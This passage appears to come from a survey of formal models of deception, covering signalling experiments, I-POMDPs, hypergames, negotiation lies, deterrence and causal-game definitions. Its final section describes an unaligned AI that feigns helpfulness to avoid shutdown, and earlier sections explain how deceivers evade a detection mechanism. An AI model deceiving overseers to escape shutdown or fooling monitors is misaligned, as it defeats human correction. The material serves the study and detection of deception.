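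Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested the idea in a game with twenty periods. In each period, the sender sees whether a hidden state is 0 or 1 and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver guesses the state and then learns whether the report was true. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth. The others are people who gain when the receiver guesses badly. In the main version, these people have to lie about half the time, and the receivers know this rate.

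A receiver who thinks in averages expects a human sender to lie with probability one half in every period. After four true reports, this receiver believes the sender is a machine with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴) = 0.8, and so expects a lie in the key period with probability only 0.1. A human sender who understands this should tell the truth four times and then lie.

About 27% of human senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, slightly outnumbering the truthful machine senders. This can't happen in the standard equilibrium. If most senders with a clean record were about to lie, a rational receiver would bet against the report, and the senders would do better to tell the truth. In the experiment, receivers trusted such senders too much, and the tactic earned more than the alternatives. In the published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) report that most receivers showed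 no caution in the key period if they had not yet caught the sender lying.

A model in which three quarters of the participants reason coarsely fits most versions of the experiment, but not the one in which the game ended right after the key period. In that version, the share of senders using the tactic fell to 5%. The researchers suggest that people may be less likely to expect naive reasoning from others when the key period comes last, but they have no firm explanation.

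### Depth of reasoning

Crawford's levels apply to a single message and response. Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (I-POMDPs), which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, extend the idea to agents that act and learn over many steps.

In an ordinary partially observable decision process, an agent can't see the true state of the world. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. In an I-POMDP, the agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the other agent. Each model specifies what the other agent believes and wants, which the first agent uses to predict what the other will do.

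The other agent may have beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, which may themselves be about the other agent's beliefs, and so on without end. The designer stops at a fixed depth to make the calculation possible. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as part of that world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents. In general, a level-k agent can represent other agents only up to level k − 1.

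An agent therefore can't correctly model one that reasons more deeply. Suppose the museum guard is a level-1 agent who models the woman at the alarm box as either a repairer or a thief who doesn't consider what he thinks. At first, he considers the two equally likely. A repairer would spend a given ten minutes working on the alarm with probability 0.9, and the thief in his model would do so with probability 0.1.

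The real thief is a level-2 agent who knows how the guard reasons, so she works on the alarm. His probability for the repairer rises to 0.9 after ten minutes and to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, after twenty. He never considered the correct model, a thief who pretends to work because she knows how he will interpret it. That model's probability starts at zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the weight of the evidence, so it stays at zero however long he watches.

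A deeper guard could represent this thief, but not a thief one level deeper than himself. Two agents of this kind cannot both have correct models of each other, because each would have to be deeper than the other. The guard might still notice that none of his models predicts the thief's behaviour well, which is the idea behind the anomaly detection in *ℵ-IPOMDP*.

However, an agent that reasons more deeply doesn't always behave differently. Crawford's level-1 and level-3 senders both lie, so a receiver who mistakes a level-3 sender for a level-1 sender still predicts the right message. A shallow agent is in danger only when the deeper agent does something that none of the shallow agent's models predict, or when the deeper agent, like the museum thief, imitates a type that the shallow agent models as harmless.

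Deeper reasoning can also fail if it assumes that others are sincere. *Toward a Unified Model of Deception* discusses the Wise Man Problem, a puzzle in which people work out a fact about themselves from what others say they know. Ordinary deduction can solve the puzzle if everyone is honest, but may fail if some of the wise men are deceitful. A solver then needs to model how inclined the others are to deceive and how they reason about deception.

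### How many levels deception needs

People seem to use few levels of reasoning. Crawford describes a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues in which one of three equally likely states, A, B or C, is true. Player 1 learns whether the state is C, and Player 2 learns whether it is A. Each player then chooses whether to bet. If both bet, they receive the amounts in the table. Otherwise, each gets 10.

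| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Suppose player 1 learns that the state is A or B. A level-1 player expects an average of 15 and bets. A level-2 player declines, realising that player 2 would refuse to bet in state A, so the bet would go ahead only in state B, where it pays 5. Now suppose player 2 learns that the state is B or C. The average is 17.5, so level-1 and level-2 players bet. A level-3 player declines, realising that a careful player 1 would bet only in state C, where player 2 gets 5.

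Players who reason far enough in this game never bet against each other, but about half of the participants' choices in the experiment were bets. Brocas and colleagues found groups of participants who behaved like level-1, level-2 and level-3 players, and another group whose choices fitted none of these levels. Nobody lies in the game, but level-1 players make the mistake a swindler needs when they accept an offer without asking why the other side is willing to make it.

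Researchers have also tested how deeply a deceiver needs to model other agents' beliefs. Dias, Reis and Paiva (2013), in *Lie to Me*, built agents for a version of the party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf. One of the five players is secretly a werewolf, who tries to eliminate the four victims before they identify it. The one-level werewolf could represent what the victims believed. It eliminated those who suspected it and tried to direct suspicion towards others. The two-level werewolf could also represent what victims thought about other players' suspicions. It tried to blend in by making the victims believe it suspected the same people they did.

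Each version played ten games. The one-level werewolf lost all ten, while the two-level werewolf won two and survived for 0.6 more turns on average. This is weak evidence that the second level helps. If both versions were equally good and won two of the twenty games between them, both wins would go to the two-level werewolf about 24% of the time. The versions also used different strategies, so the quality of those strategies may explain the result as much as depth does. But the one-level werewolf could not have used the blending strategy, which requires a nested belief.

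*The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting* (Brok, 2023) compares agents that can lie about their goals with honest ones in Colored Trails, a game in which two agents trade coloured chips that they need to reach their goals on a board. Neither agent knows the other's goal, but they can send each other messages about their goals. The agents also differ in their order of theory of mind, or how deeply they reason about each other's thinking. Higher orders generally brought a larger benefit than the ability to lie, and honest agents did as well overall as those that could lie.

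The two games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. The werewolf loses if the others learn the truth about him. In Colored Trails, both agents can gain from the same trade, and an agent that misstates its goal may be offered chips it doesn't need. Deeper theory of mind can help a negotiator find a good trade without deceiving anyone, so a benefit from it is not in itself evidence of successful deception.

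### Players in different games

The guard who mistakes the thief for a repairer is wrong about her goal, and therefore about which game they are playing. A hypergame represents this kind of error directly. In a level-1 hypergame, each player has a private version of the game, which includes what they think the other player prefers, and believes that both are playing that version. In a level-2 hypergame, at least one player knows that the versions differ and can exploit the difference. These levels count perceptions of the game, so they differ from the levels in an I-POMDP.

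*Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2011) uses level-2 hypergames to determine when deception is possible. The deceiver knows the target's preferences and what the target believes about her. The target sees every action and assumes each one reveals a preference. If the deceiver switches from one outcome to another that the target thought she liked less, he concludes that she prefers the new one and swaps the two in his ranking of her preferences.

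The deceiver's aim is to stop the target from making a particular move. Suppose that the thief wants the guard to stay at his desk and not patrol the gallery while she works on the alarm. Their actions combine into four outcomes, of which three matter here:

- x: he stays at his desk and she works.
- y: he patrols and she works.
- u: he patrols and she stops working.

The guard likes y best, because he can watch her, and u least, because the alarm stays broken. He believes she would rather work than stop, even while he watches, so he expects he can patrol with no downside.

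One day, while he is patrolling, she refuses to keep working. He takes this as evidence that she prefers u to y, and reverses their order in his model of her preferences. He now expects that if he patrols, she will stop working and leave him worse off than if he had stayed at his desk, so he stays there. She has given him a false belief about what she wants without telling him anything false.

Gharesifard and Cortés prove that this kind of deception requires an outcome like u. The deceiver must be able to respond to the target's move in a way that would leave the target worse off than if he had not moved. Otherwise, no sequence of actions can deter the target.

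They also define stealthy deception, in which every action before the final, deceptive one fits what the target already believes. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Besides an outcome like u, there must be an outcome from which the deceptive action can start. In that outcome, the target has already chosen the action the deceiver wants to deter, and he thinks she likes the outcome at least as much as y. Play must also be able to reach it through moves he would expect. In the museum, y itself qualifies. The thief needs only to work normally until the guard comes on patrol, and then stop.

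Gharesifard and Cortés give one necessary condition and one sufficient condition for deception in general, but none that is both. General deception can include actions that contradict the target's beliefs. Each such action changes how the target sees the game, so the deceiver has to plan for a target with different beliefs after each one. In stealthy deception, the target's beliefs stay fixed until the end, so the problem reduces to finding a path through a known graph. Gharesifard and Cortés give a strategy that is guaranteed to find a stealthy sequence if one exists.

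These results depend on how the target learns. The guard never considers that the woman might stop working in order to influence him. If he did, he would not need to swap anything, and the proof would no longer apply.

### The target's mistake

The accounts disagree about what the target gets wrong.

| Account | What the target gets wrong | What the target gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford's Mortals | How the sender chooses a message | What each outcome is worth to both sides |
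| Sobel, in equilibrium | Nothing, but the target lacks the sender's information | The sender's strategy |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | How the sender's behaviour depends on the situation | The sender's average behaviour |
| I-POMDPs, with a deeper deceiver | Which kinds of opponent are possible | How to update on evidence |
| Gharesifard and Cortés | What the deceiver wants, and whether her actions reveal it | What the deceiver has done |

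The remedies for deception also differ. Telling a target what the deceiver wants should help in a hypergame, but not in Crawford's game, where everyone already knows the payoffs. A target who reasons from averages needs separate statistics for situations in which lying benefits the deceiver, and a guard with too few models needs another one. Sobel's buyer can't improve his reasoning, so he has to inspect the car.

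Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment provides some evidence about the first remedy. In one version, they told receivers that human senders gained when receivers guessed badly. This made little difference the first two times people played, although they showed some learning with more experience. The receivers may already have assumed the worst about the senders' motives. Either way, knowing the motive did not stop them from trusting a sender who had told the truth four times in a row.

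## When being found out is costly

In the 2019 car-dealer model, a cautious dealer lies only if he thinks his chance of success is at least 0.75, while a reckless one needs only 0.25. These thresholds represent the dealer's character in the model, but they can also follow from what he stands to gain and lose.

### When a lie is worth the risk

None of the papers discussed here gives the rule that follows, which is an ordinary expected-value calculation. Suppose a deceiver gains G if a lie succeeds, loses L if the target exposes it, and gets H by being honest. If the lie succeeds with probability θ, it is worth θG − (1 − θ)L on average. This is more than H when

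θ > (H + L) / (G + L)

If a dealer gains nothing from honesty, H is 0 and the threshold is L/(G + L). A threshold of 0.75 then means that L = 3G, so the cautious dealer has three times as much to lose as to gain. A threshold of 0.25 means that G = 3L.

In the model's worked case, a lie has a 0.256 chance of success. If honesty earns nothing (H = 0), lying is worthwhile only if the loss is less than about a third of the gain. For a reckless dealer who could gain 300 or lose 100, the lie would be worth 0.256 × 300 − 0.744 × 100 = 2.4, so he should tell the truth if an honest answer would earn him even 3. A fixed threshold does not account for what honesty would earn.

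Suppose the museum thief values the painting at 100, getting caught at −300, and staying at home at 0. She then needs a 0.75 chance of success to break even. With a chance of 0.256, the attempt is worth 25.6 − 223.2, or about −198, so she should stay at home.

Alon and colleagues include such a comparison in their definition of deception. They count a policy as deceptive only if the deceiver expects to do at least as well with it as with any other. This excludes people who lie on impulse and against their own interests, although the logical definitions of lying include them.

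### Disbelief and later discovery

The calculation for the thief treats every failure as discovery. But if the guard merely doubts her and sends her away, she loses only an afternoon. Let b be the probability that the target believes the lie, and D the small loss if it does not. Let d be the probability that a target who believed the lie finds out in time to stop the deceiver. The lie is then worth

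b[(1 − d)G − dL] − (1 − b)D

on average, and it beats honesty when

b > (H + D) / [(1 − d)G − dL + D]

Unless d is below (G − H)/(G + L), deception is not worthwhile for any value of b, even if the target is certain to believe the lie.

Suppose a guard who doesn't believe the thief turns her away, so she loses only an afternoon worth 5 to her. A guard who believes her still has a 10% chance of catching her later, so getting past him is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. She should try if the probability that he believes her is above 5/65, or about 0.08. At a probability of 0.256, the attempt is worth about 11.6, so she should go ahead. At the same probability, she should not try when every failure means prison.

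The museum gains more from checking people after they enter than from doubting them at the door. Doubt alone deters a deceptive visitor only if the guard turns away more than 92% of people who tell her story. Raising the chance of later discovery from 10% to 25% deters her no matter how readily the guard believes her.

Some deceivers keep their gain even after discovery. A car dealer, for example, may already have the buyer's money when the buyer learns that the car is unsafe. In such cases, (1 − d)G − dL becomes G − dL, and a risk of discovery that would have deterred the deceiver may no longer do so. If the thief could keep the painting even when discovered, getting past the guard with a 25% risk of discovery would be worth 100 − 75 = 25 to her, and she would need only a 0.17 probability that he believes her. In Christian's planner, a deceiver discovered after reaching its hidden goal keeps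 its gain and also suffers no loss.

The loss L also includes the target's future trust, so it is larger for a deceiver who will meet the target again. Since d depends partly on the lie, the deceiver also has a reason to lie as little as possible.

### Hidden, phantom and decoy letters

The rules of a negotiation can determine which lies can be exposed. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) showed that agents with plans for the same blocks can sometimes gain by deceiving each other. *Mechanism Design for Automated Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) worked out which lies benefit the liar when agents divide up tasks.

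The main example has two postmen who start and finish at the post office and want to walk as little as possible. Before leaving, each declares which addresses he has letters for, and they agree on a deal to share out the letters. A postman's saving is the distance he would have walked alone minus the distance he expects to walk under the deal. They choose the deal that maximizes the product of their savings, which they calculate from the declared letters.

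A postman can lie about his letters in three ways:

- He can hide a letter.
- He can declare a phantom letter, which does not exist and which he can't produce.
- He can declare a decoy letter, which does not exist but which he can write if anyone asks for it.

Suppose a near address is one unit from the post office and a far address is two units away in another direction. Both postmen have letters for both addresses, so each would walk 6 units to deliver them alone. If both are honest, each takes one address, chosen at random, and saves 3 units on average.

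If the first postman hides his letter for the near address, he appears to need to walk only 4 units, to the far address and back. Sending him there would save him nothing, so the best deal based on the declared letters sends him to the near address, where he also delivers the hidden letter. He walks 2 units and saves 4.

A phantom letter can have the same effect. The first postman declares both real letters and invents a third for an address three units beyond the near one. The second postman won't agree to walk that far, so they agree that the first will go in that direction and serve the near address on the way. The first postman turns back after the near address and again saves 4 units. The second postman never sees the phantom letter, so he can't tell that it doesn't exist.

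Claiming a phantom letter is riskier if the postmen draw lots to decide who delivers everything, because the second postman may be chosen and ask for the letter. The first postman can avoid this risk by using a decoy, a false claim that he can make true.

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, the post office and six addresses lie on a circular road of 7 units. The first postman has letters for four addresses. Working alone, he would walk 6 units, using a shortcut past a seventh address, h. The second has letters for the other two addresses and would walk 4 units alone. One postman can serve all six addresses in 7 units, which saves 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 units. To give each postman half of this saving, the lottery must send the first with probability 9/14.

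Now the first postman claims to have a letter for h. His own round passes h anyway, so it still appears to take 6 units, but a round that serves everyone now appears to take 9. The apparent saving falls to 1 unit, and the lottery sends him with probability 11/18. When he goes, he skips h and walks only 7 units. The lie cuts his average walk by 0.22 units, from 4.5 to 4.28, and reduces the second postman's saving from 1.5 units to 0.5.

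If the letter for h were a phantom, the second postman would have a 7/18 chance of having to deliver it and discovering the lie. A fine of more than 4/7 of a unit would then cost the liar more on average than the 0.22 he gains. No fine would deter him from using a decoy, because he can write the letter he made up.

The results also depend on the shape of the road network.

| Network and type of deal | Hidden letter | Phantom letter | Decoy letter |
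|---|---|---|---|
| Any roads, fixed division | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Any roads, lottery over two shares | can pay | a large enough fine deters it | can pay |
| Any roads, lottery over the whole round | never pays | a large enough fine deters it | can pay |
| No loops, fixed division | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| No loops, lottery over two shares | can pay | never pays | never pays |
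| No loops, lottery over the whole round | never pays | never pays | never pays |

Hiding a letter no longer benefits a postman when the lottery assigns the whole round to one of the two postmen. If the other postman is chosen, the liar still has to deliver the hidden letter himself. In one example with six addresses, honesty saves a postman 4 units. Hiding a letter saves him 4.5 units when the lottery divides the addresses into two shares, but only 3.83 when it assigns them all to one postman.

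Loops matter because an extra address can add more to a long round than to a short one. Address h adds nothing to the first postman's own round but appears to add 2 units to the joint one. This can't happen on networks without loops. *The case of the lying postman* also reports that hiding letters can benefit a postman in lotteries and that decoys never help on networks without loops.

A liar in this model may need to know very little about the target. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that, when the lottery is for the whole round, a postman who knows only that his own round is longer than the other man's can construct a decoy that may help him and never hurts him. The dealer in the 2019 model, by contrast, has to simulate the buyer's reasoning to choose a lie.

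The table suggests that designers choose rules under which honesty is an agent's best strategy, and use fines only where those rules still leave an incentive to lie. Fines can fall on honest people, since a postman who lost a real letter would look the same as one who had invented a letter.

### When the lie itself has a price

Some lies burden the liar even if nobody finds out. A manager who inflates profits has to spend time reworking the accounts, and many people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) studies a sender who wants to seem better than he is and whose lying cost rises as his report gets further from the truth. This cost can also represent the risk of a fine after a random audit. In the expected-value rule, a cost c that the liar bears whether or not he is caught raises the threshold to (H + L + c)/(G + L).

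That rule takes the target's trust as given, but Kartik's receiver knows that lying is costly and interprets each report accordingly. For a simple invented example, suppose a dealer grades cars on a scale with no top. The true grade is t, he reports m, and the buyer infers a. The dealer wants the buyer to rate each car w grades too high, and he minimises

(a − t − w)² + k(m − t)²

where k sets the cost of lying. If the buyer expects every grade to be x too high, she subtracts x, so a = m − x. The dealer's best report then satisfies

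(m − x − t − w) + k(m − t) = 0

and the buyer's expectation is correct if m = t + x, which gives x = w/k.

With w = 1 and k = 0.5, the dealer adds two grades to every car. He reports a 7 for a car that deserves a 5, and the buyer subtracts 2 and infers the truth. Much like Sobel's referees, he bears the cost of lying but misleads nobody. Stopping would hurt him, because if he honestly reported a 5, she would infer a 3. Doubling the cost of lying halves the exaggeration.

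Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved that the receiver can learn the truth when the scale has no top, even if the penalty for lying is very small. Kartik shows that this fails when the scale has a top. Since the dealer exaggerates, he runs out of grades for his best cars and gives several of them the same report. The buyer can tell the poorer cars apart but not all of the best ones. Reports are almost honest when the penalty is very large, but when it is very small they are greatly inflated and many cars share the top grades.

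Even the buyer who sees a top grade is not systematically deceived, because she allows for all the cars that might have received it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani use "deception" only for creating false beliefs and exploiting them, which they consider incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis. Lying costs therefore reduce the damage that lies do to communication, but a different deterrent is needed for an agent that hides its goal from a less sophisticated target.

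### Noticing what no model predicts

Alon and colleagues give I-POMDP agents a way to deter deceivers that reason more deeply than they do. Their ℵ-mechanism (aleph) checks whether the deceiver's behaviour fits any of the target's models, and the target carries out a threat if none does.

The main test is a game of twelve rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver assumes that the sender is one of three types. Two types start with an offer close to zero and raise it after refusals, but one wants to keep at least 10% of the money and the other at least 50%. The third type makes random offers.

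The receiver does well to refuse a bargainer's offers until they stop rising. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts whatever it gets. A bargainer that can simulate the receiver therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which an ordinary bargainer would be very unlikely to make, and then drops to low ones. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low offers never count against the receiver's mistaken belief that the sender is random. In the simulations, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its minimum share.

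The ℵ-mechanism applies two tests to each type of sender that the receiver can imagine:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. It then checks whether the real sequence shrinks by a typical amount. A sender that keeps repeating a low offer produces a sequence that shrinks too much.
2. It compares the receiver's total earnings so far with the earnings it would expect from that type.

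The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. Once no types are left, it refuses every further offer. Refusing costs the receiver money too, so a receiver free to reconsider might not go through with it. The threat to refuse is credible because the receiver follows a fixed program, which the sender can simulate.

With one pair of settings, the mechanism cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The ratio can also fall when both players earn less, so this alone does not show that the receiver was better off. Without the mechanism, the receiver gets about 0.1 per round from a deceiver. When the sender wanted to keep at least 10%, most settings of the mechanism raised that amount, and the best doubled it. When the sender wanted at least 50%, the threat usually ended the game early and left the receiver with less than 0.1, and only the loosest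 settings did better.

### False alarms and adaptation

The receiver also earns less if it mistakes a harmless sender for a deceiver. It should earn about 0.5 per round against a genuinely random sender, but even loose settings reduced this to about 0.4. The probability of a false alarm was just under one half with the loosest settings and close to 1 with the strictest. Alon and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is too aggressive.

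With loose settings, the mechanism lowers the receiver's payoff by about 0.1 per round when the sender really is random, and raises it by at most about 0.1 when the sender is a deceiver with a low minimum. On those figures, the mechanism is worth having only if such deceivers are at least as common as random senders. A milder response than permanent refusal would change this tradeoff. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with a degree of confidence.

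The deceiver in these simulations knows exactly how the mechanism works. It goes on pretending to be random, but it has to vary its offers to pass the first test and make enough generous ones to pass the second. It keeps this up until the next offer it needs to make is no longer worthwhile, and then triggers the refusals. The mechanism therefore lowers the deceiver's gain from the disguise, G in the expected-value rule, but does not make the deceiver reveal itself. A deceiver that could imitate a harmless type perfectly would escape detection, but it would have to give the receiver what that type gives.

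The second game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. These are the row player's payoffs in the first table.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

A simple row player chooses the top row in this game because it yields more points on average. The column player recognises this and picks the middle column, so both get 0. A deceptive row player opens with the bottom row, as if the second table applied. The column player then picks the left column, which would be safe in the second table but loses it 4 points in this one. On average, the deceiver came out 7 points ahead, and the largest possible gap in a round is 8.

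A column player that reasons one level deeper recognizes the bluff, picks the right column while the row player is still bluffing, and gains 2. The row player can't model an opponent this sophisticated, so it dismisses the surprising moves as random errors and keeps losing. The row player, who was the original deceiver, is therefore the one that needs protection in this game.

With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player notices that its opponent's moves are not typical. It can't use the earnings test, because the players see their payoffs only at the end. It switches to the top row, which has the best worst case and is the row an honest player would have chosen. The deeper player then does best to pick the middle column, and both get 0. Unlike the threat in the bargaining game, this one does not harm the player who carries it out.

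Both games are computer simulations in which the receiver knows every harmless type exactly. A real guard has less precise expectations about repairers, so he would have to tolerate more odd behaviour or turn away more honest visitors.

### Investigation and punishment in a population

A single target may be unable to make deception unprofitable, but others can help investigate and punish it. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates this in populations of 100 agents that play a public goods game. In each game, five agents can each contribute 1 to a common pool. The simulation triples the pool and divides it equally among all participants, including those who contributed nothing. Agents can instead stay out and receive a fixed 0.3.

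In the model, the pool represents shared knowledge. A cooperator contributes true information, a defector openly contributes nothing, and a deceiver only pretends to contribute. Ordinary punishers can fine defectors but not deceivers, because they mistake deceivers for cooperators. Only interrogators can expose deceivers and fine them.

Deceivers pay a cost with two parts. The first is cognitive load, the mental effort of keeping up the pretence:

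(number of agents to deceive) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

The second is leakage, the evidence that gives a deceiver away:

(number of interrogators) × (1 − skill) × (fine)

Trust is the share of the population that does not openly defect. Skill is 0.5 and the fine is 0.8 in the main simulations.

Suppose a population has 30 defectors, 20 agents that stay out, and 50 that cooperate or appear to, including 10 interrogators. The load is 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 and the leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. The model multiplies the total, 11.5, by 4/99 to scale it to the size of one game. The resulting cost is about 0.46, which is less than the contribution of 1 that the deceiver avoids.

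Sarkadi (2024) notes in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* that, in interpersonal deception theory, leakage grows with the load. The 2021 formula instead adds the two as separate costs. It also has the odd consequence that if everyone is a deceiver, trust is perfect and deceiving takes no effort, because nobody openly defects.

Each simulation starts with only defectors and runs for 100,000 games. Agents copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try one at random. The table shows the average results of 1,000 simulations for each set of strategies. In these simulations, agents always copy a strategy that they find to be better than their own. The remaining agents stayed out of the game.

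| Enforcement | Cooperative agents | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers, in a population without deceivers | over 99% | under 1% |
| Punishers only, with deceivers | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| Centrally funded punishers and separate interrogators | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| Individual punishers and separate interrogators | 20.3% | 59.9% |
| Centrally funded agents that do both jobs | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Individuals that do both jobs | 77.0% | 15.9% |

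Introducing deceivers also brought back open defection, which the punishers had almost eliminated. About 29% of agents became deceivers and 32% became defectors.

Cooperation recovered only with individuals who both punished defectors and interrogated suspected deceivers, and only when imitation was strong, meaning that agents reliably copied better strategies. Under strong imitation, these individuals made up 74% of the population on average, though their share varied widely between simulations, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When agents copied better strategies less reliably, cooperative agents made up 27.8% of the population and free-riders 49.3%.

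Sarkadi and colleagues take this as support for decentralised regulation of information online. Part of the result probably comes from how the model deducts payoff for punishing. A centrally funded punisher loses 0.7 in every game, even when there is nobody to punish. An individual punisher loses payoff for each defector, so its loss falls towards zero as defectors disappear. A central body whose budget shrank with the number of defectors might do better than the one in the simulations.

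Raising the fine for deception reduced the number of deceivers wherever interrogators were present, but it increased cooperation only when the same agents punished both offences. In the centrally funded version, the fine had to exceed 800, a thousand times its normal value, before it began to help. If deceivers were perfectly skilled, deception became the stable strategy even against agents who punished both offences, because both costs contain the factor 1 − skill and disappear when skill reaches 1. This matches the expected-value rule, in which a fine makes no difference if d is zero.

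Some evidence suggests that the threat of punishment also deters people. Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group not just the individual may be a stronger way to reduce dishonest behaviour* summarises an experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues in which a risk of punishment reduced cheating. Punishing the whole group reduced it even more than punishing individuals did, but the 2021 simulations do not include group punishment.

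The simulations also leave out false accusations. Interrogators spend effort questioning cooperators but never fine them by mistake, so honest agents pay only a tax to support enforcement. If interrogators made mistakes as often as the ℵ-mechanism does, honest contributors would also pay fines, and contributing would become less attractive compared with staying out of the game.

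## Defining deception without reading minds

In models of the thief, the killer and the car dealer, the modeller specifies the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. A language model's beliefs are not specified this way, and philosophers disagree about whether such systems have any. Several researchers have therefore tried to define deception by an agent's behaviour or by the effects of its signals.

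### Incentives in causal games

A structural causal game is a graph in which circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before deciding. Each agent chooses a policy, which fixes its decision for every observation. Researchers can add or remove an arrow and work out how the agents would behave in the changed game.

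*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses graphs closely related to these to define deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions. In its main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the system knows which. The human sees whether it helps people and then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. It also gets 1 for helping if aligned or refusing if unaligned, and −1 for doing the opposite. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 otherwise.

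In one equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it refused. An unaligned system gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and would get 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. Ward and colleagues find an incentive to deceive here by making three comparisons:

- If the system had helped only when aligned, the human would have shut down the unaligned ones. The system's policy therefore influences the human.
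- If the human could observe the system's type, the system's behaviour would make no difference to the human's decision. So it has influence only because of what its behaviour reveals or hides about its type.
- A human who observed the type would shut down every unaligned system, but in this equilibrium the human shuts down none.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an agent has no incentive to deceive a target about something the target observes before every decision. The same is true if the agent's policy is truthful, meaning that the target always acts as if it had observed the facts. They also prove that if an agent affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, the target does best when the agent is truthful. Observing an extra fact can't lower the target's best payoff, because the target can ignore it, and a truthful agent gives the target the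 same benefit as observing the fact. In the shutdown game, the human's average payoff is 0 when the system always helps and 1 when its behaviour reveals its type.

The definition covers more than most people would call deception. In another example, an AI system is rewarded for predicting exactly where a diamond is, and gives its predictions in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, so the human can't tell whether the diamond is still in its vault. By this definition the system has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's ignorance. Ward and colleagues see this breadth as useful where safety is critical, but they also suggest distinguishing intended deception from deception that is only a side effect.

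### Belief and intention as behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, made that distinction by bringing back belief and intention and defining both by behaviour:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for choosing its act. Had the effect already been in place, it would have chosen another act.
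- An agent deceives a target about φ if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes φ, φ is false, and the agent does not believe φ.

Their example is a war game. The deceiver, say a garrison, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the garrison knows its strength. The attacker sees whether the garrison defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. The garrison gets 2 if the attacker leaves it alone, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak garrison or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the garrison always defends, and the attacker would attack only if the garrison retreated.

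Suppose the garrison is weak, and let φ be "the garrison is strong".

1. The attacker does not attack, just as it would not if it knew that φ was true. If it knew that φ was false, it would attack. It therefore believes φ, which is false.
2. The garrison gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, since the attacker would then attack. If the attacker were never going to attack, the garrison would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
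3. The garrison defends whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour does not respond to φ, so it does not believe φ.

All the conditions hold, so the garrison has deceived the attacker. The definition excludes two kinds of accident. If a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the submarine has not deceived anyone, because it did not intend the resulting decision. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in is not deceiving anyone either, because the umpire believes the call.

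Philosophers call this kind of belief acceptance, and it can differ a lot from confidence. If the probability that the garrison was strong were only 0.6, the attacker would behave the same way and would still count as believing that it was strong. The sophisticated German commander in Crawford's game also counts as believing that Calais will be attacked, because he defends it, although he gives that attack a probability of one half. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters to agents trying to influence one another's behaviour, but concede that a graded measure might be more precise.

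The test for belief also gives an odd result for the deceiver. The weak garrison has observed that it is weak, but by this test it doesn't believe this, because it would defend either way. It counts as a deceiver only because the definition follows Carson and requires only that a deceiver not believe φ. Under the same behavioural test, it wouldn't meet the traditional definition, which requires a deceiver to believe that φ is false. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

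### Training agents not to deceive

A program can check these conditions in a fully specified game. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses such a check to compare two ways of training an agent not to deceive. One method removes the arrow from the agent's decision to the target's during training, so the agent learns as if it had no influence on the target. In the war game, an agent trained this way learns to retreat when weak.

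This method fails in a second game, where the target has to guess which of three equally likely values a variable has, using only the agent's report. The agent usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. Without the arrow, the agent has no reason to report anything useful, so the target can be right only a third of the time.

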